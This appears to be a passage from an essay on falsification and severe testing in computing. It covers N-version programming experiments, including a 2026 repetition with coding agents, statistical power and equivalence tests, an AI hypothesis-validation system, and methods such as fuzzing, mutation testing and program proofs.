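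Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for this particular problem. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they advised against using N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. They did not conclude that the method doesn't work, and their data would not have supported that. On average, a vote among three of their versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, against about 700 for a single version. If errors had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million, so an engineer who had relied on that assumption would have been too optimistic by a factor of 30 or 40.

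### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment in papers and talks. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented the results.

Avizienis complained that the experiment had used "classroom programmers". The reply points out that students had written the programs in all the university experiments, including his own, and that nobody had shown that professionals would share fewer mistakes. Students might well make more random mistakes. One participant with over ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

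The critics also called the problem too small, with a specification of six pages against 64 in a later UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in both studies were tiny by industrial standards. They had hundreds of lines of code or little more than a thousand, while a medium-sized program has at least 50,000. The UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a good answer to the comparison with UCLA, but the problem was still small. Knight and Leveson had already written in the original paper that the result applies only to duplicating small pieces of a large system.

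The most serious objection was Avizienis's conjecture that a rigorous application of his own development method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of N-version programming, that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates, and that a conjecture about a better process needed its own experiment. The critics said the later UCLA study was that experiment, because it had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But a voting system compares outputs, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not counted such joint failures or tested independence.

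NASA provided a better answer than any of these. A group that included Kelly, one of the critics, ran 921,000 inputs through 20 programs written at four universities using a process close to the UCLA one, and also rejected the independence assumption. The process objection implied that a stricter process would change the result, but the result was the same.

### The 2026 repetition with coding agents

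Few people repeated the experiment, partly because writing 27 programs by hand is expensive. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five agent systems, and asked each model for a Pascal, a Python and a Rust version. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Twelve never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong output.

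Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a new reference program. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. By the 1986 calculation, 115.36 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. They observed 429 (z = 29.20), so using different agents, models and languages had not made the programs independent.

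The excess of 3.7 times is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986 partly because of how it is measured. The worst program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected under independence. An input on which two programs fail also counts the same as one on which a dozen do. Within each language there were 419 joint failures, where independence would have given about 24 in Python, 5 in Rust and 3 in Pascal. The Shape of Code gives somewhat different figures for each language, but the excess is just as clear. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

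Most of this came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), a circle of radius 1 is large enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no obtuse angle, which helps explain how programs with this mistake passed the acceptance tests.

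Ron and colleagues also asked whether voting is useful even without independence. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote on every input:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 56.25% | 68.48% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average by two thirds and eliminated the worst cases. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times. The groups that did fail failed on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the 419 that so many programs had in common. So, as expected, voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group but not the shared ones.

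The study covers a single specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language, and the models may have learned from much of the same code. This limits what anyone can infer about how large the dependence would be elsewhere. The general claim that separately written programs fail independently is still refuted, since there are now counterexamples in programs written by people and by machines.

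### Signs of a weak test

Ron and colleagues call their voting result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But they compare the vote with the average single program after 200 acceptance tests, and an engineer could instead have spent the extra effort testing one program for longer. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests and only about a 1.5% chance of passing 10,000. Where an oracle is available, longer testing might have helped as much as voting. Knight and Leveson had made a similar complaint about the university experiments, only one of which had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money.

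Almost any claim can look good against a weak enough baseline. Mayo discusses an example about swans from her Bayesian critics. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the sighting is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" on a measure that only compares those two claims. But the sighting barely tests the 90% figure, because a white swan would also be unsurprising if the true figure were 30% or 60%.

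A test is also weak if it could not have detected the error in question. In two earlier experiments on N-version programming, the researchers ran two versions and counted both as correct whenever they agreed. If both made the same mistake, the test recorded a success, so it could not have shown whether programs share mistakes, however many inputs the researchers used.

A test may also be able to detect an error but be too small to do so reliably. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, joint failures occurred on about one input in 800. With 1,000 inputs instead of a million, they would have had more than one chance in four of seeing none, and could easily have reported that the programs seemed independent. A tester can calculate this risk in advance by assuming that the claim is false to some stated degree and working out how often the planned test would miss the error.

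A weak test is harder to notice when someone has picked the measure after seeing the results. The 27 programs of 1986 make 351 pairs, and some of them behave just as independence implies. Versions 3 and 12 failed 2,297 and 427 times, so they should have failed together about once, and they did so exactly once. If a supporter of independence had reported only this pair, the perfect match would not have been evidence, because a search through 351 pairs was likely to turn up a few like it whether or not the programs failed independently. Mayo calls such choices biasing selection effects, and they are why she cares about how the data and hypotheses were chosen as well as how well they fit.

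The usual remedy is to register the measure in advance. Rubin (2025) argues that this does not help readers judge severity in Popper's sense. Rubin also argues that it does not help them judge severity in Mayo's sense if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it, because nobody then knows how often the whole procedure would go wrong. This is a reason to be suspicious of departures, but a registered plan to count joint failures across all 27 programs would still have let readers see that versions 3 and 12 were chosen later.

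## Testing statistical claims

Suppose the makers of a programming tool claim that it cuts the share of software changes that cause a failure from 10% to 8%. One failed change does not contradict this claim, which implies that about 8% of changes will still fail. Thirty failures in a row would not strictly contradict it either, since such a run is extremely improbable but possible. Most empirical claims in computing are similarly about averages or frequencies.

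### Popper's rule for improbable results

Mao, Siponen and Nathan (2023), in *Popperian Falsificationism in IS*, argue that such claims make Popper's philosophy unsuitable for information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use computing. They found 100 papers in eight of the field's journals that mention Popper or his concepts, and many of these claim to follow him. But Popper was writing about universal theories, which a single exception refutes. One well-known theory in the field explains people's use of software by how easy they find it. Almost any survey will include someone who finds a program easy to use but never uses it, so the theory is false by Popper's standard.

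Mao and colleagues also consider a milder reading, in which a study's overall result can refute a theory but a single person's result can't. They think this would still eliminate most widely tested social science theories, because nearly all have failed in some study. One example is deterrence theory, which researchers use to explain why employees follow or break security rules.

In 1934, Popper wrote that probability claims raised what looked at first like "an almost insuperable objection" to his views on method, because no finite series of tosses can contradict the claim that a coin lands heads half the time. A thousand heads in a row could be an unusual stretch of a longer, balanced series. But by the same reasoning, one could explain any regularity, including gravity, as a long accident. Popper therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible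 effect as an accumulation of accidents. They should treat results that a probability claim makes extremely improbable as ruled out, and give up the claim if they can reproduce such results at will. Probability claims remain logically unfalsifiable, but researchers who adopt the rule can treat them as falsifiable.

Researchers also have to decide how improbable a result must be before they reject a claim. Popper argued that in physics the choice hardly matters, because the numbers are so large. Suppose the claim is that 10% of changes fail. With ten million changes, a rule that excludes the most extreme 5% of results allows observed rates from 9.98% to 10.02%, and one that excludes only the most extreme 0.1% allows 9.97% to 10.03%. With 200 changes, the first rule allows 5.8% to 14.2% and the second 3% to 17%. A software researcher with 200 cases therefore has to choose a rule before seeing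 the result, because otherwise she could pick the one that supports the conclusion she wants.

A significance test is a rule of this kind. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the tested hypothesis is true. A 5% test rejects the hypothesis when p is below 0.05. One rejection does not meet Popper's standard, because a true hypothesis will fail such a test one time in twenty. Two independent tests would both reject a true hypothesis only one time in 400.

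Popper's rule answers the first objection by Mao and colleagues, though they do not discuss it. The claim "In every team that reviews its code, the tool cuts the failure rate by at least one point" is universal about teams and statistical about changes, so a well-measured team with no such cut would count against it. Their second argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to theories that do not state the conditions under which they hold. If deterrence works in banks but not in universities, the claim that it works everywhere is false, but researchers can still propose that it works in banks.

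### Why rejecting "no difference" proves so little

Researchers seldom apply such a rule to their own theory. They usually test a null hypothesis, most often that a treatment makes no difference, and take its rejection as support for the theory. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained why this barely tests the theory.

His argument starts from the premise that the hypothesis of "no difference" is almost always false, at least for pre-existing groups of people. He and a colleague had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking. Of the possible pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant association.

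Meehl then imagined drawing a theory at random from one urn and an experiment at random from another. If every experiment involves a real difference and is precise enough to detect it, a worthless theory will predict the right direction half the time. Larger samples and better instruments therefore bring a worthless theory's chance of success closer to one half. Meehl compared such a success to correctly forecasting rain for 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of April.

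In physics, by contrast, the theory itself usually predicts a number. Better measurement narrows the range of results consistent with the theory, so passing the test counts for more. Meehl (1990) wrote that a significant result in this setting, meaning a significant difference from the predicted number, is a danger to the theory.

In *The Null Is Always False (Except When It Is True)*, the psychologist Lakens (2014) disputes the premise that the null hypothesis is always false. He points out that two samples will practically always differ a little, but the null hypothesis is about the populations they come from, which may not differ. He adds that detecting a difference of a thousandth of a standard deviation would take at least 31 million participants. In computing, some null hypotheses are clearly true. For example, a tool that only tidies the comments in a program normally leaves the compiled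 code unchanged, so it does not affect how often that code fails.

But Meehl's conclusion holds even if the null hypothesis is sometimes true, because many explanations predict a difference in the same direction. For example, teams with the new tool may have fewer failures because careful programmers were the first to try it. Assigning the tool at random addresses that explanation, and Meehl granted that his argument was less convincing for such experiments. Even with random assignment, though, a prediction of "fewer failures" is easy to get right.

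In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Gelman (2026) doubts that social scientists can solve the problem by copying physics, since any precise model of human behaviour is a gross simplification. He wants them to build the best model they can and improve it as new data reveal its faults. Engineers are often better placed, because a requirement or a budget gives them a number to test against.

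### What 200 cases can show

Suppose researchers plan to compare 200 changes made with the tool and 200 made without it. The power of their test is the probability that it will reject "no difference" if the makers' claim is true. To calculate it, they first need the standard error of the difference between the two failure rates:

SE = √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 200] ≈ 0.0286

A two-sided 5% test rejects "no difference" when the observed difference, in either direction, is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 5.6 percentage points. If the true cut is the claimed 2 points, the observed cut must exceed it by about 1.26 standard errors to be significant, which happens about 10% of the time. Adding the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction brings the power to about 11%.

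Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of cases this needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The 0.84 is used because a normally distributed result has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Because the claimed difference is squared, halving it would require about four times as many cases.

If the small study finds no significant difference, the researchers have learned almost nothing, because that outcome was 89% likely if the tool works as claimed and 95% likely if it does nothing. In *Using p-values to test a hypothesis*, Lakens begins a list of common misconceptions with the belief that a non-significant result makes the null hypothesis true. Suppose 20 changes fail without the tool and 16 with it, exactly as the makers predicted. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that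 a 5% test would not reject, runs from a 7.6-point decrease in the failure rate to a 3.6-point increase.

A significant result from the small study would also be misleading, because the observed cut would have to be nearly three times the true one to reach significance. Publishing only significant results would therefore greatly exaggerate the tool's effect. About one in 28 significant results would wrongly suggest that the tool does harm.

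With 3,200 cases per group, a non-significant result would be much more informative, because it would have only a 20% chance of occurring if the claim were true. Suppose 320 changes fail without the tool and 310 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate then runs from a cut of 1.8 percentage points to an increase of 1.1, so it excludes the claimed cut of 2. Under a 5% rule, this result refutes the makers' claim but not the hypothesis of no difference.

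Training the same machine learning model twice can give different scores because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so counting test cases is not enough. Suppose a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers train it twice and treat the two runs as different methods, they will see a gap of a point or more 48% of the time. Adding test questions would only measure the same two runs more precisely, so they need more runs. With five runs for each method, the averages would have to differ by about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

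### Putting the makers' claim at risk

Suppose a cut of less than one percentage point would not justify the tool's price, so its makers claim a cut of at least one point. Researchers can test this claim with two variations on the usual method, provided they set the one-point limit in advance.

A minimum-effect test replaces "no difference" with the hypothesis that the tool cuts the rate by one point or less. If the researchers reject that hypothesis, the tool does more than the minimum. In an equivalence test, they try to reject two hypotheses: that the tool cuts the rate by a point or more, and that it raises the rate by a point or more. If they reject both, any effect is too small to matter. Rejecting the first alone refutes the makers' claim.

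Each of these is a one-sided 5% test, so the researchers can read the verdicts from a 90% confidence interval. Here are four possible results with 40,000 changes in each group, 4,000 of which fail without the tool:

| Failures with the tool | Cut, in points (90% interval) | "No difference" | "Cuts the rate by at least one point" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 2.00 (1.67 to 2.33) | Rejected | Passes the minimum-effect test |
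| 3,600 | 1.00 (0.66 to 1.34) | Rejected | Undecided |
| 3,800 | 0.50 (0.15 to 0.85) | Rejected | Refuted |
| 3,980 | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.40) | Not rejected | Refuted |

With 3,800 failures, a researcher who tested only the hypothesis of "no difference" would report a significant benefit (p ≈ 0.02), even though the data refute the makers' claim. More data also make it harder for a false claim to survive a test of what it predicts, as Meehl observed of physics.

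Minimum-effect and equivalence tests need large samples. If the true cut is two points, a minimum-effect test needs about 10,100 cases per group for 80% power. If the tool has no effect, an equivalence test needs about 15,400. Researchers can get that many cases from a web service's logs but rarely from an experiment with human programmers, where they may have to settle for testing a claim of a much larger effect.

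### Stopping early with e-values: the POPPER system

Researchers often want to stop collecting data as soon as the evidence is clear, but this is risky with ordinary tests. Someone who runs up to five independent tests at the 10% level and stops at the first rejection will reject a true null hypothesis 41% of the time.

E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values in POPPER, a system of AI agents named after the philosopher. Given a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), one agent proposes something measurable to test. A relevance checker, also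 an AI model, discards proposals that have too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, which the system converts:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The published example fits κ = 0.5, which gives e = 1/(2√p). If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is exact, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of 1/(2√p) is 1.

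The system multiplies the e-values as they arrive. The running product is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets all she has each time. If the bets are fair, the chance that she ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten, no matter how she decides when to stop. The system therefore rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which keeps the false rejection rate to at most α. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

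For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and found nothing (p = 1, e = 0.5). The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes (p = 0.0088, e = 5.33), which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits (p = 0.00047, e = 23.1). Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61.5. Huang and colleagues report 30.78, half as much, which is the result if the third test is counted as p = 1. Both figures are above 10, so the system rejected the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2.

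The guarantee holds under three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so the agent that designs the tests sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns. The decision to stop can depend only on data already used.

To measure the error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, which destroyed any real relationships, and counted how often the system still rejected the null hypothesis. They aimed for 10% at most and averaged five runs:

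| Version | DiscoveryBench (six fields) | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and does not allow early stopping. Huang and colleagues write that the full system stayed below 10% everywhere. The first figure is slightly above 10%, though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

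On hypotheses that the benchmarks count as true, the full system rejected the null hypothesis 63.8%, 58.0% and 59.1% of the time, though these rates varied between runs. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, a version that wrote its analysis code in one go rejected the null 52.6% of the time, but both versions had standard deviations of about 13 points, so five runs are too few to tell which was better. The full system did about as well on these hypotheses as nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, and worked 9.7 times faster.

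A badly chosen test can produce a wrong p-value, and the e-value calculated from it will then be wrong too. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate on the interleukin-2 data was 78%. Newer models also make such mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks for AI agents, describes how GPT-5.4 detected outliers in a dataset, fitted a linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery.

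### Is refuting a null hypothesis what Popper meant?

Gelman (2014), in *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, distinguishes two ways of using tests. A confirmationist rejects a null hypothesis and takes this as evidence for her preferred hypothesis. A falsificationist derives predictions from her preferred hypothesis and checks whether they fail. The POPPER system is confirmationist by this standard, despite its name. When it rejects the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, it labels as "validated" the hypothesis that the gene does have an effect.

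The system also cannot refute the hypothesis it was given. The worst possible test result, p = 1, only halves the running total, and a later success can make up for it. The system labels a hypothesis that fails every test "unvalidated", the same label it gives a true hypothesis that it lacked the data to support.

Mayo defends a limited version of this kind of inference. In *“Fusion-Confusion?” My Discussion of Nancy Reid* (2017), she calls it a glaring fallacy to go from a significant result to one's favourite explanation, unless that explanation and the null hypothesis are the only possibilities. She also thinks that sound uses of significance tests are Popperian. Either ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 or it doesn't, so refuting one establishes the other. But the system tests "does not regulate" only indirectly, through statements such as "the activity of these genes is uncorrelated", and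 genes can be correlated without one regulating the other if both respond to something else.

Meehl's problem applies here too, because if nearly everything in a large biological dataset is slightly correlated, most of these small null hypotheses are false whether or not the gene regulates anything, and the first of the three conditions fails. The measured error rates don't reflect this, since shuffling the columns removes the misleading correlations along with those caused by regulation. The error rates show that the system rarely finds patterns in noise, but not how often it draws the wrong conclusion from real patterns.

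A test closer to Popper's idea would start from the hypothesis itself. If ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 in a certain type of cell, disabling ZAP70 there should change interleukin-2 production by at least a stated amount, and a smaller change would count against the hypothesis. Similarly, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail. They worry that agents can produce endless plausible analyses, from which people publish the favourable ones.

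### Hahn and Lakens on exploration

In October 2025 the statistician Richard Hahn published a blog post contrasting Popper with John Tukey, who championed exploratory data analysis, the practice of plotting data to find what nobody expected. Hahn complained that Popperians treat hypothesis testing as real science and the search for hypotheses as blind guesswork. He compared this to calling all music except classical noise, and assuming that jazz must therefore be easy. He argued that exploration can be skilled and well directed even when nobody knows how often it leads to false claims.

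Hahn's main example of a Popperian was Lakens, whom he appeared to quote three times. A year later, Lakens (2026) replied in *About not quoting Lakens, a well-respected modern day Popperian, by Richard Hahn* that he had written none of the three passages and that an AI system had generated them. He says two are far from his views and the third summarises a paper he co-wrote on exploratory research in sport science. That paper's abstract describes exploration as "a crucial step in scientific knowledge generation" and warns of problems when researchers don't report it openly.

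Lakens does not hold the position that Hahn attacked, and neither did Popper, who thought a good hypothesis could come from anywhere. Hahn is still right that exploring data takes skill, and Lakens does not deny this in his reply. Their exchange was mostly about who had said what, though they may also differ over how much a finding is worth before anyone has controlled the error rate.

Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, rejects the distinction. He argues that a plot can surprise only someone who expected something else, so exploring data also means checking them against a model, usually an unstated one. He advises researchers to state the model because this makes its faults easier to find. Rubin notes that neither statisticians nor philosophers have agreed on a formal definition of the distinction.

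Researchers don't need a definition if they keep track of how they found a result. Suppose the tool shows no overall benefit, and its makers then look at 20 separate groups of changes and find a significant cut only in changes to database code. If the tool does nothing and the groups are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%, so the finding is weak evidence. The effect could still be real, since the tool might catch a mistake that is common in database code. The makers can state how large a cut they expect there and test that on changes they haven't yet looked at.

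## Testing programs and machines against their requirements

The claim that a program meets its specification is an engineering theory about every permitted input, and testing is an attempt to refute it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Computers are much faster now, but they also work with longer numbers. Two 64-bit numbers can be paired in 2¹²⁸ ways, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Dijkstra added that the multiplier would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime,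 but every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones people would need.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions, because a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are few enough. Two 16-bit numbers have only 4.3 billion combinations, which would take about four seconds to test at the same speed. Even then, the tester assumes that the function always gives the same result for the same input, which is false if the result also depends on the clock or on something left in memory. In most other cases the tester has to choose which inputs to try, and the choice determines how severe the test is.

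### Generating inputs that might break a program

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to find one that violates it. A sorting program needs at least two properties. Its output must be in ascending order, and it must contain each number exactly as often as the input did. The first property is not enough on its own, because a program that sorts but drops repeated numbers would satisfy it, as would one that always returns an empty list.

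The choice of generator strongly affects the chance of finding a bug. If the tool picks numbers from 0 to 9 instead of random 32-bit ones, 99.96% of ten-number lists contain a repeat, so the program that drops repeats will almost certainly fail on the first list. Many tools then simplify the counterexample by deleting items and lowering numbers while the program keeps failing. Here they would end with the list 0, 0, and the programmer could easily guess what is wrong.

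Fuzzing tests a program on a stream of partly random inputs, usually to make it crash. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, calls the inputs "not-so-randomized". Purely random inputs can take too long to get past even a simple check. If a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes, for example, a purely random file will get past this check once in 4.3 billion tries on average. Many fuzzers therefore record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that get further than earlier ones, and alter those. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets slightly further than the others. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random each time will then find all four in about 4,000 tries on average.

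*Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a bounded model checker found three bugs in production software for handling web requests and data files. Fuzzing and several tools that watch for errors in running programs had missed all three. The checker translates a program into a logical formula and searches for any input, up to a size limit, that would violate a stated property. In one of the bugs, a number too large for its storage space wrapped round to a small one, which happens for so few inputs that a fuzzer may never try one.

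### Planting faults to measure a test suite

Mutation testing estimates how severely a suite of tests checks the claim that a program meets its requirements. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault meant to make that claim false, and runs the tests on every copy. The suite's score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test.

Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery when an order's total, in whole pounds, is at least 50. The programmer has tested it with orders of £20 and £80, and both results were right. A tool then alters the condition in six ways:

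| Altered condition for free delivery | Caught by £20 and £80 | Caught after adding £49 and £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total is 50 or less | Yes | Yes |
| Always | Yes | Yes |
| Total is more than 50 | No | Yes |
| Total is at least 51 | No | Yes |
| Total is at least 49 | No | Yes |
| Total is more than 49 | No | No |

The original tests catch only two of the six alterations. They run every line of the program but barely test where the limit lies. Adding two tests raises the number caught to five. No test can catch the last alteration, because "more than 49" and "at least 50" mean the same for whole pounds. No general procedure can recognise all such harmless alterations, so someone has to check the ones the tests miss.

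The score measures how well the tests detect the faults that the tool plants, which are mostly small slips. Programmers also introduce faults by misunderstanding the problem. A test suite could catch every altered symbol in a correct program and still miss a misunderstanding like the one about circles in the 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Deciding whether an output is right

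All of these methods need an oracle, a way to tell whether the program's output is right. The oracle problem is that often nobody can say what the right output is, because people usually write programs to find answers they don't already know. A fuzzer avoids the problem by testing only the weak claim that the program doesn't crash.

Sometimes a second program can serve as the oracle, like the reference program that Knight and Leveson used. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may access what. It has a production version written in Rust and a model, about a tenth as long, written in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports that the Cedar team compares the two on about 100 million random tests every night. The model takes 5 microseconds a test and the production version 7, so a night's tests take only about 20 minutes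 of computing. Cedar's developers have proved properties of the model, but they need the tests to check whether the production version behaves like it.

A tester who has no second program to compare against can check how outputs relate to one another. Few people know the sine of 1.234 radians, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. These checks are easy to automate, but some wrong programs pass them. A "sine" program that always returns 0 satisfies the first relation, and a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged satisfies the second. Testers therefore combine several relations, or add a few cases whose answers someone has worked out by hand.

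### Falsification as a search

Control engineers use the word "falsification" for a family of algorithms. Each algorithm takes a simulation of a machine, such as a car, and a requirement about its behaviour over time, and searches for inputs that make the simulated machine break the requirement.

Take the requirement that a car's speed always stays below 120 during the first 20 seconds. If v(t) is the speed at time t, the score of a run is its smallest margin:

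ρ = the minimum of 120 − v(t), for t from 0 to 20

Suppose the algorithm tries three runs:

| Run | Highest speed | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half throttle | 106 | 14 |
| Three-quarter throttle | 114 | 6 |
| Full throttle, no braking | 122 | −2 |

The negative margin in the third run means the simulated car broke the requirement. An ordinary test would have shown only that the first two runs passed, but the margins also show that the second came closer to failing, which suggests pressing the throttle further. A search that follows the falling margin can get stuck where every small change makes the margin larger, so some algorithms occasionally accept a run with a larger margin to escape.

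Scores can mislead when a requirement combines different quantities. Suppose the engine must also stay below 4,750 revolutions a minute, and a run leaves margins of 14 in speed and 300 in revolutions. The combined score is the smaller number, 14, even though the engine is within about 6% of its limit and the speed is only within about 12%. An input that pushes the engine closer to its limit may therefore not change the score.

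Tools of this kind compete every year. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe this year's eight entrants, which generally had ten attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The speed requirement above was one of them, and these are some of the results when the inputs had a fixed format:

| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Successful attempts | Mean simulations when successful |
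|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At random | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Statistical model of the margin | 5 of 10 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | Tree search | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GLLMPro | Suggestions from GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

Ψ-TaLiRo had a harder task than the others, because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the car.

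The random baseline ran 15,000 simulations without a failure. If even one input in 5,000 broke the requirement, there would have been only a 5% chance of this, so counterexamples are rare. But GPT-5, a language model from 2025, found one in the first simulation every time. GLLMPro's prompts gave it the original names of the inputs, "throttle" and "brake", and anyone who knows what those do would try full throttle first. Its training data may also have included descriptions of this public benchmark. But for the requirement that the car stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while the random baseline needed only 48. Khandait and colleagues did not name an overall winner.

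No tool found an input that violated the requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser. One algorithm, Part-X, also estimates the share of possible inputs that would violate a requirement, and its upper limit here was 0.0027%, at 95% confidence. That limit may be unreliable, because Part-X gave an upper limit of zero for a requirement on second gear even though it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random search found a violation of the gear requirement after 74 simulations on average, so probably more than 1% of inputs violate it.

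The organisers also check the reported counterexamples and could not confirm all of them. In one case the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected inputs of exactly 61.2, which the file format had rounded up from slightly lower values. Even a confirmed counterexample refutes only a claim about the simulated car, so finding out whether the real car exceeds 120 requires driving it.

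### What a proof settles

Dijkstra concluded from his multiplier that nobody could convincingly demonstrate a program's correctness without looking at how it works. For example, one of his programs finds the remainder when a is divided by d. It sets r to a and dd to d, then doubles dd until dd is larger than r. Then it halves dd until dd is back at d, and after each halving it subtracts dd from r if dd is not larger than r. When a is 100 and d is 7, dd rises to 112, the program subtracts 56, 28 and 14, and r ends at 2.

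To prove this correct for every a ≥ 0 and d > 0, Dijkstra showed that two statements hold once the doubling is over and remain true after each later step:

0 ≤ r < dd

a − r is a multiple of d

The second holds because the program only ever subtracts multiples of d. The first holds because r is less than twice dd just after dd is halved, so either r is already less than dd or one subtraction makes it so. At the end dd equals d, so r lies between 0 and d − 1 and differs from a by a multiple of d, which makes r the remainder. This short argument covers more cases than any computer could test.

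But the proof assumes exact arithmetic for numbers up to 2a, as Dijkstra pointed out. Suppose a machine's numbers stop at 255 and then wrap around to 0. Given 250 and 7, dd reaches 224 and doubles to 448, which the machine stores as 192. The next doublings give 128 and then 0. Doubling 0 never produces a number larger than 250, so the program runs forever, even though the proof contains no mistake.

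The value of such proofs was bitterly disputed. Some pioneers had hoped that proof would replace testing. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a short note by the AI researcher John McCarthy, compares trying a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and calls the practice "a mathematical disgrace". The British computer scientist Tony Hoare had written that people could, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone.

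De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the first major attack on program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, retold it, generalised it and used it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. A proof about a program, they argued, can't earn belief in this way because it is too long and dull for anyone to read. They added that real specifications change daily, and that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal.

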